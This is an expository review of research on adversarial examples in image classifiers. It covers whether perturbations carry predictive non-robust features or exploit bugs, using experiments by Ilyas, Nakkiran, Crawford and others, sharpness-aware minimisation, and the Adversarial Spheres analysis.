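Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine kinds of animal, and more than half of those classes are dogs. If the test photographs follow the same proportions, the Restricted ImageNet figures depend heavily on how well the networks recognised dogs, and the CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret.

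The fixed-target result is more striking because the network could more easily have learned to match the visible animals with their shifted labels. Ilyas and colleagues checked for this by also scoring its answers against the shifted labels. It scored 16.2% on those, compared with 43.7% on the real labels, which shows that it relied mostly on the perturbations.

Making the fixed-target images with an adversarially trained network instead reversed the outcome. The new network trained on them scored 5.8% against the real labels and 65.5% against the shifted ones. Small changes to an image rarely alter a robust network's prediction, so the perturbations made with it contained little that the new network could use, and the new network learned from the visible animals.

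Networks could also do well on the standard test images because researchers have spent years tuning their methods to those images. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs. The random-target network scored 55% and the fixed-target network 44%.

Other researchers have found the same effect. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, used a different network and reached 77.1% and 42.8%. All four results are well above chance on CIFAR-10, but the fixed-target figures differ by about ten points, so the strength of the preference for hidden patterns probably depends on details of the training.

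Whether networks prefer the hidden pattern to a visible one also depends on the dataset. Kumano and colleagues ran the fixed-target test on MNIST's handwritten digits, and accuracy was 38.4% with an ℓ2 attack but only 10.3%, which is chance, with an ℓ∞ attack. With an attack that altered a few pixels, accuracy was 0.7% on MNIST and 16.8% on CIFAR-10. The MNIST score is so far below chance that it suggests the network had learned the visible digits with their shifted labels, as a person would have done.

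### Did visible features leak into the perturbations?

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that the visible content was still somewhat useful with random targets, which were supposed to make it useless. He showed that robust features could account for an accuracy of at least 23.5%, out of the 88% reached by a network trained on random-target images.

Engstrom and colleagues explain how this can happen with a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The feature is robust if an attacker can shift it by only 0.1. Under random labels, its average agreement with the label starts at zero. PGD then pushes every image towards its target label, so the feature ends up 0.1 higher in images labelled "cat" and 0.1 lower in images labelled "dog", and its average agreement with the label rises to 0.1. A network can amplify this faint signal, and the same feature works very well on natural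 photographs.

When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the random-target images, a new network trained on them reached 25.2%. Perturbations made with a robust network should contain mostly robust features, so this also suggests that leakage raises accuracy more than ten points above chance. The 63.3% for random targets is therefore higher than fragile patterns alone would produce.

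Leakage can't explain the fixed-target result. In the same example, a cat labelled "dog" starts with a feature value of +1 and ends at +0.9. The feature still indicates "cat", and its average agreement with the label across the training set is −0.9, so a network that learned from it would get natural photographs wrong. Engstrom and colleagues say concern about leakage was one of their main reasons for building the fixed-target set. Because leakage can't inflate it, the 43.7% result (or the replication's lower 33.4%) is a much better measure of what fragile patterns can do. Those figures may even be too low, since the visible features were training the network to give wrong answers.

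Another worry is that PGD may add predictive patterns to an image only as a by-product, while something else fools the model. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, gave this some support by constructing adversarial examples that don't transfer and that teach a new network nothing useful. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the perturbations outweighed the visible features in the fixed-target set, which a faint by-product would not have done. This reasonably answers the suggestion that the patterns were faint, but it doesn't show that every part of a perturbation, or every adversarial example, relies on them.

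### Learning from another model's mistakes

Another objection is that the numbers, even if correct, may have a different explanation. In his comment *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Eric Wallace showed that networks can learn from a model's mistakes in other settings too. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise MNIST digits from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Results like this suggest that the fixed-target network was learning from the first network through the labels, a process called distillation, and that adversarial perturbations were just one way of passing the knowledge on.

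Engstrom and colleagues agree that something like this is happening. Suppose a fairly accurate model associates green backgrounds with frogs, and so labels a horse in a field as a frog. A new model trained on such errors would learn to associate green with frogs, which would help it recognize real frogs. But they argue that distillation is the same as their own hypothesis. The second model must be learning features from the first rather than copying its weights, because the experiment works across architectures. And if those features help the second model classify natural photographs, they must predict the label there.

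Engstrom and colleagues also reject a comparison with simple linear models. Someone can recover a linear model exactly from its answers to random points, even meaningless ones, if there are slightly more points than the model has inputs. Deep networks are far more flexible, and Engstrom and colleagues cite work by Milli and colleagues, who could not reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its answers to random noise.

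This reply refutes the claim that the patterns are meaningless. But Wallace's results weaken a stronger reading of the experiment, that only fragile features can be learned from labels that look wrong. A green background is easy to see and hard to remove with a small perturbation, yet a network can learn it just as well from another model's mistakes. The fixed-target experiment is evidence about fragile patterns because the perturbations are small and the visible content is misleading.

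### Why a perturbation can contain a whole dataset

Kumano and colleagues explain mathematically, for a simple case, how an alteration designed to fool one network on one picture can teach another network about thousands of others. Their network has one hidden layer and is trained for an unlimited time to separate two classes, and the training images are nearly orthogonal to one another. Two images are orthogonal if multiplying their matching pixel values and adding the results gives zero. This sum, written ⟨x, z⟩ for images x and z, is large when the images are alike.

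An earlier theorem by Frei and colleagues shows that such a network labels a new image z by the sign of

F(z) = Σ λₙ · yₙ · ⟨xₙ, z⟩

where the xₙ are the training images, the yₙ are their labels and the λₙ are positive weights. The network compares z with every training image and takes a weighted vote. To change the vote as fast as possible within an ℓ2 budget of ε, an attacker with target label t adds

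η = ε · t · S / ‖S‖, where S = Σ λₙ · yₙ · xₙ

S is a weighted sum of all the training images of one class minus a weighted sum of all the training images of the other. Every perturbation adds or subtracts a small multiple of S, so it is made from the training images, though it may look like noise.

When a second network trains on the perturbed images with the target labels tₙ, its own vote has two parts:

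(Σ κₙ · tₙ · ⟨xₙ, z⟩) / (Σ κₙ) + ε · F(z) / ‖S‖

The κₙ are again positive weights. The left-hand part comes from the visible images and their wrong labels, and with random targets its terms mostly cancel. The right-hand part comes from the perturbations, and its terms all have the same sign as the first network's answer. For a test image that slightly resembles all N training images, each with d pixel values, the left-hand part grows no faster than d/N, while the right-hand part grows like d/√N. With enough training images, the second network therefore gives the same answer as the first. The exceptions are test images that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

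The theory also predicts that a network can learn from perturbations added to random noise. Kumano and colleagues tested this, since using noise removes any chance that a mislabelled photograph happens to contain the right object in the background. The trained networks scored 27.9% on MNIST and 30.2% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 10% for guessing, but only 10.2% on CIFAR-10. The prediction has therefore held for simple images but not for natural ones. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise and photographs may differ too much for the network to carry over what it learned.

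The theorem's assumptions are far from practice. For 50,000 training images of equal length, it requires the inner product ⟨x, z⟩ of any two different images to be less than about 1/150,000 of ⟨x, x⟩, and real photographs are far more similar than that. It also requires the perturbation to shrink as the training set grows, while attackers in practice use a fixed limit on its size.

*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removes most of these restrictions. It allows any data, any budget, a limited training time and an ordinary one-step gradient attack, but it requires a very wide hidden layer, whose number of units grows at least with the square of the number of pixel values. The weights of such a network hardly change during training, which makes it much easier to analyse. The perturbation is again a weighted sum of the training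 images, plus a remainder that matters less as images get larger.

The two networks then agree on a test image if three conditions hold. The first two require the image to be far enough from each network's decision boundary, as estimated by a simplified formula for that network. The third requires the two formulas to give the same answer, which comes close to assuming the agreement that the theorem is meant to explain. Still, the formulas involve only the data and the perturbations, so once the first network has been trained and attacked, one could check the third condition without training the second network.

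These theorems explain how perturbations can carry class information, but they don't show that the information is fragile. Kumano and colleagues say in the earlier paper that they do not consider whether the perturbations are robust or non-robust features. The second network copies whatever the first one learned, which could in principle include robust patterns too. The evidence for fragility has to come from experiments such as the fixed-target one.

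### What transfer adds

The other main support for the too-smart account is transfer, in which adversarial examples made for one network also fool another. On this account, transfer happens because separate networks learn the same fragile patterns. To test a further consequence of this explanation, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinary networks of each architecture. The architectures that learned most from the perturbations were also the easiest to fool.

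*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* tested the link from the other direction, using a method of Nakkiran's. The attack had to fool one network without changing the answers of a group of networks with the same design but different random starting weights. The resulting perturbations hardly transferred, and new networks learned almost nothing from them. Their accuracy fell from 62.0% to 11.3% with random targets, and from 33.4% to 7.8% with fixed ones.

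Both results fit the too-smart account, but they would also fit a defect shared by networks of similar design and training. An architecture similar to ResNet-50 might, because of that similarity, both share its defects and learn easily from its perturbations. Five architectures are too few to rule this out. In the other test, the group of networks had the same design and training as the attacked network, so a defect common to all of them would have transferred and looked like a feature of the data.

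The accuracy on natural photographs is better evidence than the transfer of attacks between networks. Suppose every convolutional network had a built-in tendency to answer "cat" when an image contained a certain pattern, and the pattern was no more common in pictures of cats than in other pictures. Attacks using the pattern would transfer perfectly, but a network trained on them would learn nothing about real cats. A shared defect like this can't explain an accuracy of 43.7%, or even 33.4%, on natural photographs.

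Networks trained in similar ways may still share a preference for fragile patterns, even if photographs also contain sturdy patterns that predict the label. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) prove that, on a simplified type of data containing both kinds of pattern, ordinary gradient descent mainly learns the fragile ones, while adversarial training strengthens the sturdy ones. Engstrom and colleagues also allow for such a preference, saying that not every model has to learn a given fragile pattern, even if it is useful. If real networks behave the same way, attacks transfer partly because the patterns are in the data and partly because the learners are alike, and a different learner could do without some of those patterns without losing accuracy.

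## Do all adversarial examples exploit predictive patterns?

Some adversarial examples do not exploit predictive patterns. In 2019 Nakkiran showed how to fool a network with changes to images that another network can train on while learning almost nothing about the real classes. He found these "adversarial bugs" for nearly every image he tried, but ordinary attacks seem to find them mainly when they are allowed to change the image only very slightly. The share of adversarial examples that are bugs is uncertain, because researchers have to infer it from the responses of similar networks to the same image.

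### Fooling one network and not its copies

Nakkiran began with a guess about how PGD works. Suppose an attacker wants a network to label a dog as a plane. Planes usually appear against blue sky, so following the gradient towards "plane" may make the picture slightly bluer. The added blue would also push any other network that associates blue with planes towards that label. The rest of the change would exploit how the attacked network happens to respond to images unlike any natural photograph.

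To isolate the second part, he trained ten more ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, each from different random starting weights. His attack minimises

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where f is the attacked network, t is the target class, the fᵢ are the ten other networks and y is the correct class. The first term rewards changes that make f answer "plane". The second penalises changes that make the other networks less sure of "dog". With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attack fooled f on 98.6% of images. Nakkiran then tried the same images on a new ResNet-18 that was not one of the ten. It gave the target label for 0.8% of them, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD.

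He then repeated Ilyas and colleagues' fixed-target experiment, in which each altered image gets the label of the next class in the list. The table shows how often the newly trained networks gave unaltered test photographs their real label and how often they gave them the shifted one.

| Attack used to make the training images | Real labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
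| Non-transferring, ℓ∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The networks trained on non-transferring examples scored far below chance on the real labels because they had learned to give the visible objects the wrong names, and nothing in the perturbations counteracted this. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports 11.3% accuracy in its replication with random targets. This is clearer evidence that the perturbations held almost no information about the classes, because the visible objects don't help predict a random label.

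The first row also complicates the original result. Ilyas and colleagues found that a network relied more on the hidden patterns than on the visible objects, but in Nakkiran's ℓ∞ run the network relied more on the visible objects.

His attack doesn't strictly exclude predictive patterns. It only requires the other networks to keep their original predictions, so a perturbation could add a pattern for "plane" and cancel it with one for "dog". The near-chance accuracy suggests that the perturbations carry little usable information.

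Nakkiran also built a dataset that he argues has no fragile pattern to exploit. Its images are either all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a rule based on overall brightness withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained on this data was robust after one pass. But once it had fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. Nakkiran suggests that memorising the wrong labels made the network's output change very steeply between images. Engstrom and colleagues note that the fragility does not appear without label noise or overfitting.

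Engstrom and colleagues accept all this. They say they meant to claim only that many adversarial examples come from predictive patterns, not that all do, so fixing bugs would still leave networks fragile. That could be true whether bugs cause a few adversarial examples or most of them.

### How many ordinary attacks are bugs?

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford and colleagues tried to measure what proportion of adversarial examples exploit predictive patterns. For each network they attacked, they trained four others that differed only in their random starting weights, and averaged the four networks' class probabilities. If an altered image changes this average a lot, they infer that the attack manipulated patterns in the data that all such networks learn. If the average hardly changes, the attack probably exploited a quirk of the attacked network.

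They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon distance. If P is the list of class probabilities for the original image, Q is the list for the altered image and M is the midpoint of the two, then

distance = √(½ · KL(P‖M) + ½ · KL(Q‖M)), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(c) · log₂(P(c) / M(c))

and the sum runs over the classes c. The distance is 0 if the two lists are identical and 1 if they have no class in common. Crawford and colleagues divide it by the average distance between natural images of the two classes involved. A score of 1 means that the four networks see as large a change as between a real dog and a real plane, and a score near 0 means that they barely react.

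On an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful PGD attacks scored below 0.10 with a budget of 1/255. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. It also fell for an adversarially trained network, but at larger budgets, from 36.6% at 8/255 to 3.5% at 32/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than exploiting a predictive pattern, and that PGD tends to exploit predictive patterns once the budget is large enough to reach them.

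A cut-off of 0.10 is low. If the four networks' confidence in "dog" drops from 98% to 95%, and the difference goes to "plane", the distance is about 0.07. A drop to 90% gives about 0.15, even though the networks would still answer "dog". An attack can therefore score above 0.10 without fooling the other networks, and the measure may count some attacks as exploiting shared patterns when those patterns contributed little to the attacks' success.

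Low-scoring attacks succeeded on more of the test images at 3/255 than at 1/255, even though their share of successful attacks fell. The network mislabelled about a third of the images at the smaller budget and almost all of them at the larger one, so low-scoring attacks rose from roughly 22% of the test images to 38%. The 0.2% at 8/255 doesn't mean that bugs are rare at that budget, because Nakkiran's attack found one for nearly every image. Nakkiran writes that whether adversarial examples are features or bugs "depends on how you find them". PGD keeps lowering the loss after the label has changed, so it tends to go on into patterns that other networks share.

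Crawford and colleagues also looked for independent evidence of the difference. They had trained their networks on images with random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, which encourages a network to use patterns that survive such changes. They then applied the same random changes to adversarial examples made with a budget of 16/255. The networks still assigned the attacker's label to 95.1% of the ordinary PGD examples, but to only 3.9% of those made with Nakkiran's method, and 85.7% of the latter went back to the correct label.

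This is good evidence that his examples work differently, but weaker evidence about the low-scoring attacks in the main measurement. PGD found those attacks using much smaller budgets and without having to keep other networks' answers unchanged. That constraint may itself produce unusually delicate images.

### Does agreement between networks come from the data?

The measure assumes that whatever networks with different random starting weights have in common comes from the data. But the networks also share an architecture and training method. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) compared decision boundaries, the surfaces between images that a network labels differently. Repeated runs of one architecture gave very similar boundaries, which is why Crawford and colleagues cite the work, but changing the architecture visibly changed them. Some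 of the agreement between runs must therefore come from the architecture. Like the transfer tests, the measure would count a useless quirk shared by every ResNet-50 as a pattern in the data.

Some evidence suggests that a shared architecture isn't enough to make networks agree. *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019) compared the order in which networks learn to classify individual images correctly. On real datasets, networks with the same architecture followed a similar order, even when they trained on different samples from the same source. On some synthetic datasets, networks with the same architecture seemed to learn the examples in different orders, although they all learned the task. Real data evidently help networks agree. Still, networks that agree about natural images could disagree about tiny perturbations of them.

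The measure could also be wrong in the opposite direction. If only some networks learn a certain predictive pattern, an attack on that pattern won't fool the others and will look like a bug. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, found signs that fragile patterns vary in this way. They made test images whose labels matched only the features of one chosen network, then showed them to a separate, ordinarily trained network. It labelled 58.3% correctly when the chosen network was also ordinarily trained, and 79.9% when the chosen network had received a little adversarial training. Networks apparently share more of their slightly sturdier features than of their most fragile ones. For example, if only one of two networks recognised dogs partly by the texture of the nose, an attack on that texture would fool only that network, even though the texture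 does predict dogs.

Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the premise may fail for some architectures and datasets, and that bugs and predictive patterns probably lie on a continuum. Their percentages are best taken as estimates for one architecture and one kind of attack. Training a network on only the low-scoring PGD examples would be a more direct test, because if those examples are bugs, the network should learn nothing about natural photographs from them.

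### Removing bugs without losing accuracy

Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss around a few adversarial examples as they changed the pixels in random directions. Low-scoring examples sat in narrow dips, where a small random change was enough to undo the attack. The surroundings of high-scoring examples were about as flat as those of natural images. This led them to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for flat regions of the loss. It minimises

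the average, over labelled images (x, y), of the maximum of L(θ + v, x, y) over all weight changes v of size at most ρ

Adversarial training has the same form as sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), but it perturbs the image instead of the weights. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He et al., 2024) explains why learning to tolerate one kind of perturbation might help with the other. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, changing either W or x shifts the layer's output, so later layers that tolerate the shift from one may also tolerate the shift from the other.

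In tests on CIFAR-10, SAM raised accuracy under PGD attacks of size 1/255 from 37.9% to 56.4%, while standard accuracy stayed at about 94.5%. An adversarially trained network had 81.8% accuracy under the same attack, but its standard accuracy was ten points lower.

Zhang and colleagues credit the improvement to robust features. They analyse the same kind of data as in the earlier example of a thousand weak clues, where one sturdy number predicts the label with probability p and n weak clues have an average size of η. They compare the weight that a linear classifier gives the sturdy number with the total weight on the weak clues. For ordinary training, the ratio is

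ln(p / (1 − p)) / (2nη)

Adversarial training with a budget of ε multiplies this by η/(η − ε), so a budget of half of η doubles it. SAM multiplies it by about 1 + 2ε²/3, where ε now limits the change to the weights, so a limit of 0.3 adds only 6%. The model therefore predicts a small effect in the right direction, but the derivation doesn't show that the same mechanism produced the 18-point gain in a deep network.

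Crawford and colleagues think that SAM mostly removes bugs. The table compares their SAM-trained ResNet-50 with the ordinary one.

| Budget | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Attacks below 0.10, ordinary | Robust accuracy, SAM | Attacks below 0.10, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

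At 1/255, SAM reduced the share of test images lost to low-scoring attacks from about 22% to about 6%. The share lost to other attacks rose slightly, from about 12% to 15%, so on this measure the whole improvement came from fewer bugs.

Crawford and colleagues also estimated how large a change is needed to manipulate the patterns the networks share. They used the gradients of the four other networks to design each attack, then checked whether it fooled the network being tested. The smallest successful change averaged 0.013 per pixel value for both the ordinary and the SAM-trained network, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained one. On photographs of house numbers, SAM also did not make the patterns harder to manipulate. These results favour Crawford and colleagues' explanation, provided that their score separates bugs from predictive patterns.

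If they are right, part of the fragility supports the view that gradient descent is too dumb. SAM used the same images and architecture as standard training, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests it did not lower standard accuracy, so accurate classification did not require the bugs it removed. But the benefit disappears once perturbations reach 5/255, where both the SAM-trained network and the standard one fail on almost every image.

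### Useful to which learner?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* challenges the other half of the argument, that fragile patterns are broadly useful. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that a truly useful pattern should help in more than one kind of training. They consider success in supervised learning, where the network receives the labels, too easy a test, because a network can learn to classify images by a meaningless mark that someone planted in the training set.

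They compared supervised learning with three methods that train on images without labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to represent two altered copies of the same picture in a similar way. Masked image modelling hides parts of a picture and teaches the network to fill them in. Diffusion models learn to remove noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal representation and tested it on natural photographs. They divided each method's accuracy by the accuracy it achieved when trained on the original images, and reported the lowest of the four ratios.

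On CIFAR-10, the worst relative score was 0.791 for images made to contain robust features and 0.307 for images made to contain only non-robust ones. For a method that reaches 80% on the original images, guessing would score about 0.125. The non-robust features were therefore somewhat useful to the other methods, but much less useful than the robust ones.

A defender of the too-smart account can object that this comparison is biased against fragile patterns. In the non-robust set, the visible content of each picture is unrelated to its label, and only faint details match the label. Training with labels rewards a network for detecting those details, but a network trained without labels mostly learns to represent the visible content. In the robust set, the visible content matches the label, so any method that learns to represent that content will do well. The low score may therefore show that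 the other methods miss faint details, rather than that those details don't predict the label.

The comparison with planted marks also has a weakness. A planted mark doesn't help a network classify natural photographs, because they don't contain it. The networks of Ilyas and colleagues did classify natural photographs, so the patterns they had learned must occur in those photographs.

But one experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues is harder to explain away. They extracted fragile patterns from a network trained by contrastive learning and added them to random photographs. Contrastive training on these images gave 41.8% accuracy, while supervised training gave only 22.2%, even though it used the labels. When they started from random noise instead of photographs, contrastive training gave 60.0% and supervised training 18.7%. Different training methods seem to pick up different fragile patterns,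 each predictive to some degree.

Attacks also transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when they had the same architecture. This result depends partly on the attack. An attack on the contrastive training loss reduced classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, whereas one that pushed the network's representation of the altered image away from that of the original reduced it to 33.2%. The researchers accept that the separation between training methods is not absolute.

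Ilyas and colleagues' definition of usefulness requires only a correlation with the label, and these results do not contradict it. But they are evidence against the stronger idea that any good learner would use the same fragile patterns, since the training method appears to matter at least as much as the architecture.

### Why robustified images don't make a robust network

If removing fragile patterns from the training images were enough to make a network robust, ordinary training on the robustified images should reproduce most of the robustness of the adversarially trained network used to make them. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, the adversarially trained network kept 83.2% accuracy at 3/255 and 61.6% at 8/255, while the network trained on the robustified images kept only 42.2% and 2.0%.

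Weak testing explains little of this gap. Li, Wang and colleagues attacked a similar imitation at 4/255, and its accuracy was 14.4% under 1,000 steps of PGD and 12.4% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. Random flips, crops and colour changes during training made more difference, raising accuracy under AutoAttack from 4.3% to 12.8%, which is still low.

Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that fragility comes from the model as well as the data. One version of this idea is that adversarial training protects a network against bugs, but its imitation never receives that protection. Crawford and colleagues expected to confirm this, but found evidence against it. Only 9.6% of successful attacks on the imitation at 8/255 scored below 0.10 on their measure, so most appeared to exploit patterns that similar networks share. When the researchers used the imitation to make another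 set of robustified images, the results looked like the random pictures they started from, with no visible trace of the label. This suggests that the imitation had gone back to using fragile patterns.

Those patterns could have survived in the images because of what Springer and colleagues call entanglement. A picture that shows the whole shape of a dog also shows its nose, and the fine texture of the nose predicts "dog" as well. An image made to contain the sturdy pattern will often contain the fragile one inside it, and ordinary training can use either. (Entanglement here is an overlap within the image. It is separate from superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions.)

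To test whether fragile patterns are related to sturdy ones, Springer and colleagues trained networks on adversarial perturbations with random or fixed target labels, so that they would learn fragile patterns, and then tested them on robustified images. If the two kinds of pattern were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than chance.

With random targets, the CIFAR-10 network scored 21% to 23%, where guessing gives 10%, but the leakage of robust features described earlier could account for this. With fixed targets, which avoid that problem, it scored only 11% to 14%. Fixed-target scores on nine groups of ImageNet animals were 22% to 24%. The stated chance level was 11%, but it would be higher if dogs made up a large share of the test images. Some fragile patterns seem to be parts of sturdier ones, but the experiment doesn't show that most are.

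Entanglement may also not fully explain the gap. Crawford and colleagues used other networks trained on the same robustified images to judge attacks on the imitation, so a shared artefact of those images would count as a predictive pattern. A fixed set of images also gives the correct label only at particular points. Adversarial training repeatedly finds the point near each image where the current weights do worst and corrects the network there. The imitation's weak points move as its weights change during ordinary training, and the robustified set doesn't indicate where they are.

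## Does training miss a simple robust rule when one exists?

Training misses a simple robust rule on at least one artificial task. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart two spheres, one inside the other. Davis mentions this experiment, cited in later papers as *Adversarial Spheres*, in support of the "too dumb" reading. One network made no errors on 20 million test points, but an attack could still find errors close to typical points. Nobody knows whether an equally accurate robust rule exists for photographs, but one certainly exists for the spheres, so researchers can see how far training falls short of it and look for the reason.

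### A task with a one-line solution

Each input x is a list of 500 numbers, the coordinates of a point in 500-dimensional space. Its length ‖x‖, the square root of the summed squares, is its distance from the centre. Half of the points lie on an inner sphere of radius 1, and half on an outer sphere of radius 1.3. To generate a point, the researchers drew 500 numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and rescaled them to the right length. This method makes every direction equally likely and can produce unlimited new points.

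The rule "outer if ‖x‖ is greater than 1.15, otherwise inner" is always right. Głuch and Urbanke (2019) note in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* that it stays right even if an attacker moves each point by up to 0.15 in any direction. No rule can withstand much more, because an attacker who could move points farther could put an inner point and an outer point in the same place.

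### No errors in 20 million tests

Gilmer and colleagues first trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers and 1,000 hidden units. A ReLU unit outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise outputs the input unchanged. They used Adam, a version of SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight, for a million steps with 50 fresh points each, or 50 million points in total. The trained network then made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

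To find errors anyway, they adapted PGD. After each step that raised the loss, they rescaled the point to put it back on its original sphere, so it kept its correct label and was as likely as any other point to turn up in the data. The nearest errors this attack found were on average 0.18 away from random starting points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

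The ideal rule makes no errors on the spheres themselves, however far an attacker moves a point along them. Pushing an inner point outward by just over 0.15 would make even the ideal rule misclassify it, which may make a distance of 0.18 seem unimpressive, but that push takes the point off its sphere.

Flat slices through the space show why random testing missed the problem. In a slice along two random directions, the network's boundary was close to the ideal circle. In a slice that included one direction found by the attack, the boundary was badly warped, and the network confidently labelled some points of length greater than 2 as inner. In a slice along two such directions, it mislabelled the entire outer circle. The mislabelled regions take up so little of the sphere that a random point almost never lands in one.

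The problem also depended on the number of dimensions. The attack found no errors below 100 dimensions, although this doesn't prove that there were none. The average distance to the nearest error settled at about 0.7 in 100 dimensions and about 0.18 in 500. Overfitting is a poor explanation, because the 500-dimensional network's loss on fresh points was below 10⁻⁹.

### Wrong on most axes, right on almost every point

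A ReLU network is hard to analyse, so Gilmer and colleagues also built a simpler one that suits the task. It has a single hidden layer, whose units square their inputs. If W is the matrix of hidden weights, the output is

w · (sum of the squared entries of Wx) + b

where w and b are learned constants, and b is negative. A positive output means "outer".

Multiplying by any matrix amounts to a rotation, a stretch along each axis, and a second rotation. The second rotation does not affect the sum of squares. If z is the input after the first rotation and sᵢ is the stretch along axis i, the output is therefore w · Σ sᵢ²zᵢ² + b. The network changes its answer where this is zero, which is where

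Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1, with αᵢ = w · sᵢ² / (−b)

This boundary is an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched or squashed along each of its 500 axes.

On the inner sphere the zᵢ² add up to 1, so Σ αᵢzᵢ² is a weighted average of the coefficients αᵢ. If no coefficient is above 1, the average can't be either, and the network labels the whole inner sphere correctly. Any coefficient above 1 makes the network mislabel the point one unit along that axis. On the outer sphere the zᵢ² add up to 1.69, so by the same reasoning every coefficient must be at least 1/1.69, or about 0.59. The network labels every point correctly only if all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1.

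When the researchers limited training to a million points, the network again made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were outside this range. In one place they report 325 wrong coefficients out of 500 and an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰, but a histogram caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. The figures may come from different training runs, but in both cases the boundary was wrong along well over half of the axes.

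The network can still be accurate because a random point has roughly 1/500 of its squared length along each axis. The sum Σ αᵢzᵢ² is therefore close to the plain average of the coefficients, where those that are too high cancel those that are too low. Gilmer and colleagues write that the model "sums 'incorrect' numbers together and obtains the correct answer".

Suppose the coefficients follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3. About a quarter of them are then above 1 and another quarter below 0.59, so about half of the axes are wrong. To estimate the error rate, write a random inner point as zᵢ = uᵢ/‖u‖, where the uᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The network mislabels the point if

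Σ (αᵢ − 1) · uᵢ² > 0

Each uᵢ² has mean 1 and variance 2, so this sum has mean Σ (αᵢ − 1) and variance 2 · Σ (αᵢ − 1)². Here the mean is 500 × (−0.2) = −100. The variance is 2 × 500 × (0.2² + 0.3²) = 130, so the standard deviation is about 11.4. An error requires the sum to land at least 8.8 standard deviations above its mean, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸ under the normal approximation. The approximation is rough this far into the tail, and the true probability could easily differ by a factor of ten or more.

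To repeat this calculation, readers need the appendix to the paper, because the formula in the main text uses the variance in place of the standard deviation and omits a minus sign. With those errors, it would give this network an error rate of 78%.

An attacker can deliberately cause an error by enlarging a point's coordinates on the axes with high coefficients and shrinking the others. In this example, moving a typical inner point about 0.33 along the sphere is enough to fool the network.

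### Why the nearest error is never far away

Gilmer and colleagues also prove that errors on the inner sphere must be close to most of its points. If a model labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a random point on it to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The theorem gives this bound only up to a constant factor, but the formula closely matched distances that the researchers measured in simulations.

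The theorem holds for any model because its proof uses only the set of misclassified points. A 1977 result by Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman shows that, of all sets of a given size on a sphere, a cap is the farthest on average from the rest of the sphere. A cap is the piece that a flat cut slices off. In three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface begins 98% of the way from the centre to the pole. In 500 dimensions it begins only about 10% of the way, because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever pole one chooses. Even if all the errors lie in one cap, they are therefore about 0.10 away from a typical point, and any other arrangement brings them at least as close on average.

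Reducing the error rate increases the distance very slowly. According to the formula, cutting errors by a factor of about 10,000, from one in a hundred to one in a million, only doubles the distance, to 0.21.

To compare real networks with the bound, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, using three architectures, five training-set sizes and four random starts for each combination. The largest had eight layers and 29 million parameters. Every network whose error rate was high enough to measure on a million test points had errors at about the distance the formula gives for that rate. So these networks, though very different, were about as robust as their accuracy allowed.

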